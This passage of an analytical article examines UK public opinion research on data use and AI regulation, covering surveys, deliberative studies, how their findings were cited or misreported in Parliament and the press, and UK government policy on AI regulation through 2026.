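| Believers (mostly "true") | 38% | 37% | 33% | 9% | 22% |
| Don't knows | 23% | 34% | 41% | 19% | 7% |
| Disbelievers (mostly "false") | 14% | 20% | 34% | 21% | 25% |
| Everyone | 100% | 36% | 34% | 13% | 17% |

(The Cautious figures for the Aware and the Disbelievers are what remains after subtracting the other three columns from 100%.)

Taylor and colleagues conclude that people who are more aware of data uses are more negative about them. The Aware were the most likely to be Critical, but the share who were either Critical or Cautious was almost the same among the Aware (77%) as among the Don't knows (75%). Awareness therefore seems to be linked more to how strongly people object than to whether they object at all. The share was much lower among the Disbelievers, at 54%, which makes sense because someone who doubts that organisations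 do these things would be less bothered by them.

Age may partly explain the Disbelievers' low figure. They made up 26% of respondents aged 18 to 24 but 9% of those aged 65 or older, and young people were less critical in general. Age does not explain the Aware's figure well, since they were about equally common in every age group. Some Disbelievers may also have been answering without reading the questions carefully, since a quarter of them were in the group that agreed with nearly everything.

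The survey's design limits what the result can show about learning. The researchers told everyone the correct quiz answers before asking for their opinions, so even the Disbelievers had just found out that many of the practices were real. They also surveyed people only once, so the result cannot show whether the knowledge or the critical views came first. Learning about data may make people critical, but people who distrust technology companies may also read more about them.

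The quiz mostly tested whether people knew what organisations do, with little on the benefits or on legal protection. On protection, 56% of respondents wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their data without permission. Correcting that reassuring mistake would presumably make people more worried, the reverse of what the deficit model predicts. Taylor and colleagues say they measured awareness in a loose sense, not detailed knowledge. They were unsure about one statement they had counted as false, that organisations track people's eye movements online, which 48% of respondents thought was true.

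### Awareness, use and confidence

People who spend more time online tend to worry less about data and AI, which suggests that greater awareness does not simply make people more worried. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, Lloyds found in 2021 that 74% of people with low digital engagement were concerned about entering personal details on websites and other digital tools, compared with 58% of those with very high engagement. In the 2019 Oxford Internet Survey, 72% of people who did not use the internet were concerned about threats to privacy online, compared with 52% of users. The CDEI found that worry about AI fell as people's familiarity with digital technology rose.

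These figures and the Living With Data survey can both be right because they measure different things. Awareness is knowing what organisations do with data, use is how much a person does online, and confidence is feeling able to cope with the risks, by spotting a scam or changing a setting. Plenty of people use a phone all day without knowing where their data goes, and regular use probably builds confidence without adding much awareness. In the location data dialogue, participants who knew more about data protection practices were generally less concerned about security, which seems to reflect confidence.

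The causation may also run the other way, with worry about data use keeping people offline. Lloyds found that 44% of people who were offline said being able to easily stop organisations from using their data would encourage them to go online.

In a survey by the Me and My Big Data project, 71% of people with the lowest data literacy were uncomfortable with companies passing data to third parties, compared with 74% of those just above average and 66% of those well above it. Discomfort did not rise or fall steadily with literacy. Teaching everyone to the highest level might reduce it a little, but on this evidence most people would still be uncomfortable.

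### Information about safeguards and information about benefits

A literature review that Administrative Data Research UK published in 2020 seems at first to conflict with the fifth finding. The Ada Lovelace Institute quotes it as reporting several studies in which people became more accepting of data use after learning about data protection and governance. The location data dialogue had the same result. Most participants said they felt safer and more trusting as they learned about the ICO and how it could hold organisations to account. One said they had begun with "zero trust". Hearing what police must do before they can obtain personal data also reassured people.

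The fifth finding is only that raising awareness of *benefits* will not increase trust, so there is no direct conflict. Learning that a regulator can fine a company gives people a reason to expect better behaviour from it, whereas learning that data is useful does not. Telling people about safeguards also requires real safeguards, which fits Peppin's advice to make organisations more trustworthy. But elsewhere in the review Peppin writes that "understanding alone does not engender trust", which is too sweeping if it includes understanding the rules.

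The claim about benefits is also less secure than it looks. Peppin supports it by citing, among other studies, BritainThinks' *Trust in data*, which reports on focus groups for the CDEI in 2021. *Trust in data* found that people often think badly of data use because bad examples are more memorable, and Peppin takes this to mean that lack of awareness is not the cause. But it also found that people don't see the good that data does in their lives, which is a kind of lack of awareness. When participants discussed 12 particular cases, their concerns became less prominent where they saw large benefits to society.

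A specific, believable benefit can therefore win people over to a specific use. None of these studies tested whether a publicity campaign about data in general could do the same. Peppin's scepticism about such campaigns is reasonable, but it is more a judgement than a finding.

Some of the demand for regulation comes from people who have heard of the ICO. In the location data dialogue, many participants learned about the law and still doubted that anyone could enforce it against large multinational companies.

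### Objections to deliberation

People at the Institute's 2022 roundtable who had run deliberative exercises said that participants often leave with attitudes very different from those they arrived with. Connected by Data worries that people who did not take part may distrust the outcome as a result. For example, a minister who cites 50 well-briefed people in support of a Biometrics Act would still face millions of voters who have not heard the evidence.

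The usual reply is that deliberation shows what members of the public might conclude if they had the time and information, rather than predicting what voters will say tomorrow. Similarly, a jury's verdict does not have to match the opinion of people who read about the trial in a newspaper. The comparison is partly fair, but courts have an authority that a research institute lacks. An organiser can earn some trust by publishing the materials and the speakers' names, and by letting people with opposing interests check them, as the Biometrics Council's oversight group did. Surveys can then test whether the wider public accepts the conclusions.

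The other difficulty is that participants ask for rights they already have. Members of the Biometrics Council wanted everyone to be able to find out what information an organisation holds on them and for how long, which the UK GDPR already lets people ask for. Participants at the roundtable suggested giving people more time, varied materials, practical examples and someone to answer questions. They also suggested showing people the consequences of their proposals, such as what it would be like to receive all the information they say they need. Something like this happened in the CDEI's research on algorithms, where some participants became more realistic about how much they would read.

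People may also ask for an existing right because they doubt that companies respect it. Some people in the location data dialogue feared that companies would change the terms after getting their consent. The law already restricts this, but they did not trust companies to obey it. Neither better briefing nor a new law that repeated the old one would remove that worry. These participants lacked evidence that someone enforces the rules, and some of them suggested publicising cases in which a regulator has taken action.

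## The review in UK policy debate and the surveys that followed

The only known citations of the review in policy debate are the Institute's own, and there is no documented case of it changing a government decision. The Institute's later surveys about AI have received much wider attention in the press and in Parliament.

### How the Institute used the review

The Ada Lovelace Institute cited the review in *Input to the Global Digital Compact*, its submission to a United Nations consultation on shared principles for digital technology. The submission lists the review first among eight pieces of the Institute's research on public attitudes. It also makes one of Peppin's main arguments, that governments should aim for trustworthy uses of data instead of trying to raise trust, but its footnote on the deficit model cites a 2004 academic article, not the review.

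The Institute relied on the review more heavily when it turned from data to AI. On 26 October 2023, a few days before the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it published *What do the public think about AI?*, a new evidence review for policymakers. Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia (2023) drew on 14 surveys, nine deliberative exercises, six sets of interviews or focus groups and one piece of peer research. They searched online by keyword and assessed the quality of what they found. This is closer to a systematic method than Peppin's selection, though they don't list the keywords or the studies they rejected.

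Seven of Field Reid and colleagues' footnotes cite the 2022 review. The most important supports the statement that "the public demand regulation around data and AI", for which they give four sources: the 2022 review, the Institute's citizens' juries on data in health emergencies, the Citizens' Biometrics Council and Doteveryone's survey. The 2022 review had already drawn on the other three, so citing them separately counts their evidence twice. Only the Biometrics Council was mainly about a kind of AI.

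Other evidence in the same passage is newer and closer to the subject. In a public dialogue for the NHS AI Lab, for example, participants wanted some independent oversight of decisions about access to health data. On foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Field Reid and colleagues had only one qualitative study, by the CDEI, and they acknowledge that the evidence was limited. Participants in that study liked the idea of using these models to summarise large amounts of data, but worried about errors, lost jobs and a lack of human feeling in difficult conversations.

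### Parliament and the law on automated decisions

No MP, peer, minister or parliamentary committee is known to have referred to the review in the debates on data protection or on the 2023 white paper on AI. People in government may still have read it, since a private briefing leaves no public record.

The Institute had opportunities to use the review when giving evidence to Parliament. Parallel Parliament (2023) lists it as a witness on 10 May 2023 before the MPs examining the Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill, which grew out of the 2021 consultation. On 17 October 2023, Michael Birtwistle, the Institute's associate director for law and policy, gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry. In the transcript of the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), he mentions neither the review nor any survey of public attitudes.

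Birtwistle instead drew on the Institute's research on regulators. He told peers that few regulators had powers over the companies that develop foundation models, that Britain had no regulator for recruitment, and that overseeing AI properly would cost tens of millions of pounds a year. The peers were asking who should regulate and with what powers, and evidence that people want regulation does little to answer that. The review's own list of gaps includes what "better" regulation would look like outside a few fields.

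In its 2022 response on the 2021 proposals for automated decisions, the government decided not to remove Article 22. Nothing on record connects the review to that decision. The bill that followed lapsed at the 2024 general election. Labour then introduced its own, which became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

Under the old Article 22, an organisation could make a significant decision about someone entirely by automated means only if the person consented, a contract required it or another law authorised it. The new Act keeps tight limits mainly for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. In other cases an organisation can rely on most of the usual legal grounds for using data, including its own "legitimate interests". It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.

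Ministers therefore dropped their plan to remove Article 22 in 2022, but three years later Parliament enacted much of what removal would have done in practice, with safeguards. The safeguards include the right to challenge a decision, which participants in the Which? study had considered essential. Critics doubt that people will be able to use this right. Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) that legal analysis commissioned by the Institute had found existing routes to redress would fail most people in most cases.

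Campaigners objected to both bills on wider grounds. In *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, written for Connected by Data, Tennison argued that the Conservative bill removed important rights and missed a chance to build public confidence. Labour's bill replaced the ICO with an Information Commission, and the Open Rights Group complained in *Data Use and Access Bill will fail to protect public* that ministers would choose the Commission's members and set their pay. This complaint is relevant to the opinion evidence because people tend to say they want an independent regulator.

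### The Ada–Turing surveys

While the data bills were going through Parliament, the Institute began a series of surveys with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The surveys improve on most of the evidence in the 2022 review because they are explicitly about AI and use probability samples. In the presentation *How do people feel about AI?*, Modhvadia, one of the researchers, says that public debate had tended to treat AI as one thing that was either helpful or harmful. The surveys cover specific uses instead.

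The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) reports the first wave, a survey of over 4,000 adults in Britain in November 2022. Respondents considered 17 uses of AI and thought 11 of them beneficial. About nine in ten saw a benefit in using AI to detect the risk of cancer, but people were more worried than hopeful about targeted advertising. ChatGPT was not yet public, so neither this wave nor the 2022 review covers attitudes to chatbots like it.

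The second wave followed in November 2024. The National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) ran it on its probability-based panel, as its *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* explains. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports that respondents considered eight uses of AI, six of them repeated from the first wave. By then 40% had used a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

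The result that attracted most attention was that 72% of 3,513 respondents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, compared with 62% in the first wave (Ada Lovelace Institute, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 2025). The next highest figure reported was 65%, for procedures for appealing against decisions, while 61% said they would be more comfortable with more information about how AI had contributed to a decision.

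The first wave covered Great Britain and the second the whole United Kingdom, but this difference can explain very little of the rise. Northern Ireland has about 3% of the UK population, so even if everyone there had said yes, the figure for Britain alone would still have been about 71%. The ten-point rise is also far larger than chance would normally produce between samples of this size.

The meaning of the rise is less certain. People can say that a law would make them more comfortable without thinking it worth the drawbacks, and the question didn't include any. Others may want a law but expect to remain uneasy about AI after it passes. The answer also depends on how worried people already are, since a law would do little to reassure someone who is relaxed about AI. Between the waves, concern rose for all six uses of AI that were covered in both, while the perceived benefits stayed about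 the same. Some of the rise in people saying a law would make them more comfortable could therefore reflect growing worry among people whose views on regulation had not changed.

Two other questions in the second wave come closer to measuring support. Some 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public. Over 75% wanted government or independent regulators, rather than private companies alone, to oversee safety. The first question is hard to disagree with, because few people would leave a seriously harmful product on sale. The second is more informative because it offers a real alternative, although "government or independent regulators" covers very different arrangements.

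### From "more comfortable" to "in favour"

Several news reports presented the finding that laws would make people more comfortable with AI as a demand for legislation. UKTN's *British public demands AI laws despite government's hands off approach, survey finds* (2025) described the question accurately in its opening line, but then called the rise from 62% an increase in "the desire for AI regulation". Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* also reported comfort as support in its headline, although its text said that laws would make people "more at ease". The Institute's own press release had encouraged this reading by quoting Octavia Field Reid, an associate director, on "a growing desire for regulation".

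The figure changed again on 29 October 2025, when Birtwistle and Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster, gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. (Neither members nor witnesses had been able to correct the transcript.) This time Birtwistle did rely on opinion research, but he used the Ada–Turing survey and other recent polling, not the 2022 review. He said that for 72% of people regulation was "the number one thing" that would increase their comfort. Regulation was the most popular answer, but people could give more than one, so the figure doesn't show that 72% put it first.

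Fong then told the committee that 72% "wanted to see more regulation", whatever their politics. He attributed this to an Oxford Internet Institute study of over 3,700 people. The description fits a different survey, by Ipsos for the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* gives that survey's sample as 3,727 UK adults. Fong seems to have combined that survey with the Ada–Turing result. A committee member who took the exchange at face value would have believed that two separate surveys had produced the same 72%.

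### The December 2025 poll

The Institute commissioned a further poll in late 2025, this time entirely about regulation. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) describes it as a nationally representative poll of 1,928 UK adults. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89% supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers, but according to Parker, 89% said it was important that AI is regulated independently, and 1% said it was "not at all" important. People can think independence is important without supporting a new body with a particular set of powers, and existing regulators such as the ICO are already independent of the companies they oversee.

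The poll did ask about particular powers separately. It found that 89% wanted the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of tools found to cause harm, 85% wanted them to be able to remove such tools from public access, and 82% supported mandatory safety testing.

Unlike the question about comfort, some of the statements in this poll included a drawback:

| Statement | Result |
|---|---|
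| AI products should not be rolled out until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down" | 89% agreed |
| Ethical or social objections can justify limiting or banning some uses of AI, despite the economic gains | Almost three-quarters agreed |
| Britain needs to match other countries' progress on AI, "even if this means lighter rules" | 38% agreed |
| The government should prioritise UK AI companies, even if that means not using more powerful foreign products | Less than a quarter disagreed |

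These results are better evidence than the 72%, because respondents at least had to consider that safety might involve trade-offs. Most still chose safety, but the trade-offs were vague. Nobody had to say whether they would accept a year's delay to a cancer test or a more expensive service, and few technologies could meet the standard of being "proved to be safe". People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read out, which would inflate the first two results. Doteveryone's forced-choice question in 2020 avoided that problem by also describing the case for lighter regulation, and 64% supported heavier regulation.

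Parker reports disagreement in the last row of the table and agreement in all the others, so it isn't clear how many people wanted to favour British companies and how many had no view.

### Evidence from outside the Institute

Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, which reviews studies of American and British opinion, also reports broad support for regulating AI, but little confidence in either technology companies or governments to do it on their own. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* reaches much the same conclusion. This is awkward for ministers and campaigners, since a new law would depend on a government that many people don't trust to apply it well. In the Institute's poll, 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's.

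In July 2025, British Social Attitudes, a long-running series of reports on public opinion, published a chapter on how people's political orientation shapes their attitudes to AI and its regulation. *Artificial intelligence* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025) starts from the view that AI "is not politically neutral", because it raises questions of power and fairness. If so, people on the left and right could agree that AI needs rules and still want different ones. The chapter isn't an independent check on the Ada–Turing surveys, because three of its six authors work at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the other three at the Alan Turing Institute. Helen Margetts, one of the three from the Turing, also co-wrote the Tony Blair Institute's report.

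*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026), a more independent source, combines five focus groups with a survey of 2,911 UK adults. YouGov collected the survey answers in December 2025 for Diffusion, the publisher. Diffusion reports in its summary that 78% wanted the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, or a similar organisation to have "real powers" to make AI safe. Some 70% thought AI companies should get creators' permission and pay them when training models on their work. Diffusion also says that AI had united supporters of Reform UK and the Greens, parties at opposite ends of British politics. The findings fit the Institute's and add to the evidence of general support, but these headline figures don't show how firm that support is, because they don't weigh the protection people wanted against any drawbacks.

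The Tony Blair Institute reached a different policy conclusion from similar evidence. Its report *What the UK thinks about AI* describes a public that sees AI as both a risk and an opportunity, and in which even people with good experiences of AI worry about its effects on society. Hersey (2025), in *UK think tank calls for better-resourced regulators not new legislation for AI*, reports that 39% saw AI as a risk to the economy. The think tank advised ministers to strengthen existing regulators and avoid an all-encompassing AI bill. Both it and the Ada Lovelace Institute regard public trust as a condition for wider use of AI, but they disagree about whether winning that trust requires a new law. None of these surveys asked people to choose between a new law and better-funded regulators.

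### Why ministers have preferred existing regulators

Successive governments have made existing regulators responsible for AI in their own fields. *AI regulation in the UK*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, traces the policy to the Conservative government's white paper of March 2023. The main argument for the policy is that AI's risks depend on how it is used. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute told the Communications and Digital Committee that a model writing poetry poses different risks from one recommending medical treatment, and that existing regulators might be best placed to design any new rules. Katherine Holden of techUK added that a flexible system can adapt as the technology changes, whereas the European Union had to revise its draft law in a hurry when generative AI arrived.

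Birtwistle accepted the point about context, but replied that the approach works only if regulators have enough money and power and if every important use has a regulator. A flaw in a foundation model can spread to thousands of products, but a medical regulator can require changes only for medical uses. Ostmann and Holden agreed that regulators needed more resources. The dispute was more about whether existing bodies could regulate AI than about whether it should be regulated.

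Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In office, the party put more emphasis on growth. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan encouraged regulators to promote innovation, and Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said that Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it" while giving business political stability. In December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill", preferring to legislate where ministers identified a specific need. The Institute's poll came out a day later (Hersey, 2025, *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*).

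Parker argues that there is no need to choose between regulation and growth. She cites a study in which most GPs saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to using AI, and says that police forces have hesitated to adopt newer biometric systems without a clear legal framework. These examples are more relevant to the growth argument than another poll would be, because they concern organisations that might buy the technology. But they support clearer rules in medicine and policing, which ministers could provide without a general AI law.

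The position shifted in 2026, under Andy Burnham. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. That month, ministers proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

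A general AI bill still has no timetable. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive legislation in September, with obligations proportionate to risk. In its reply of 20 November, the government stressed the role of existing regulators. Ten days later, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that agreement on international principles should come before further national legislation. He hopes to secure a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027, but accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner.

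*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists what the compact should cover, including human control, openness about risks and checks by independent experts. Much of this resembles what people have asked for in surveys and citizens' juries. But Burnham said he was acting because AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He based that warning on advice from the AI Security Institute and conversations with the heads of AI companies, and the announcement mentions no research on public opinion.
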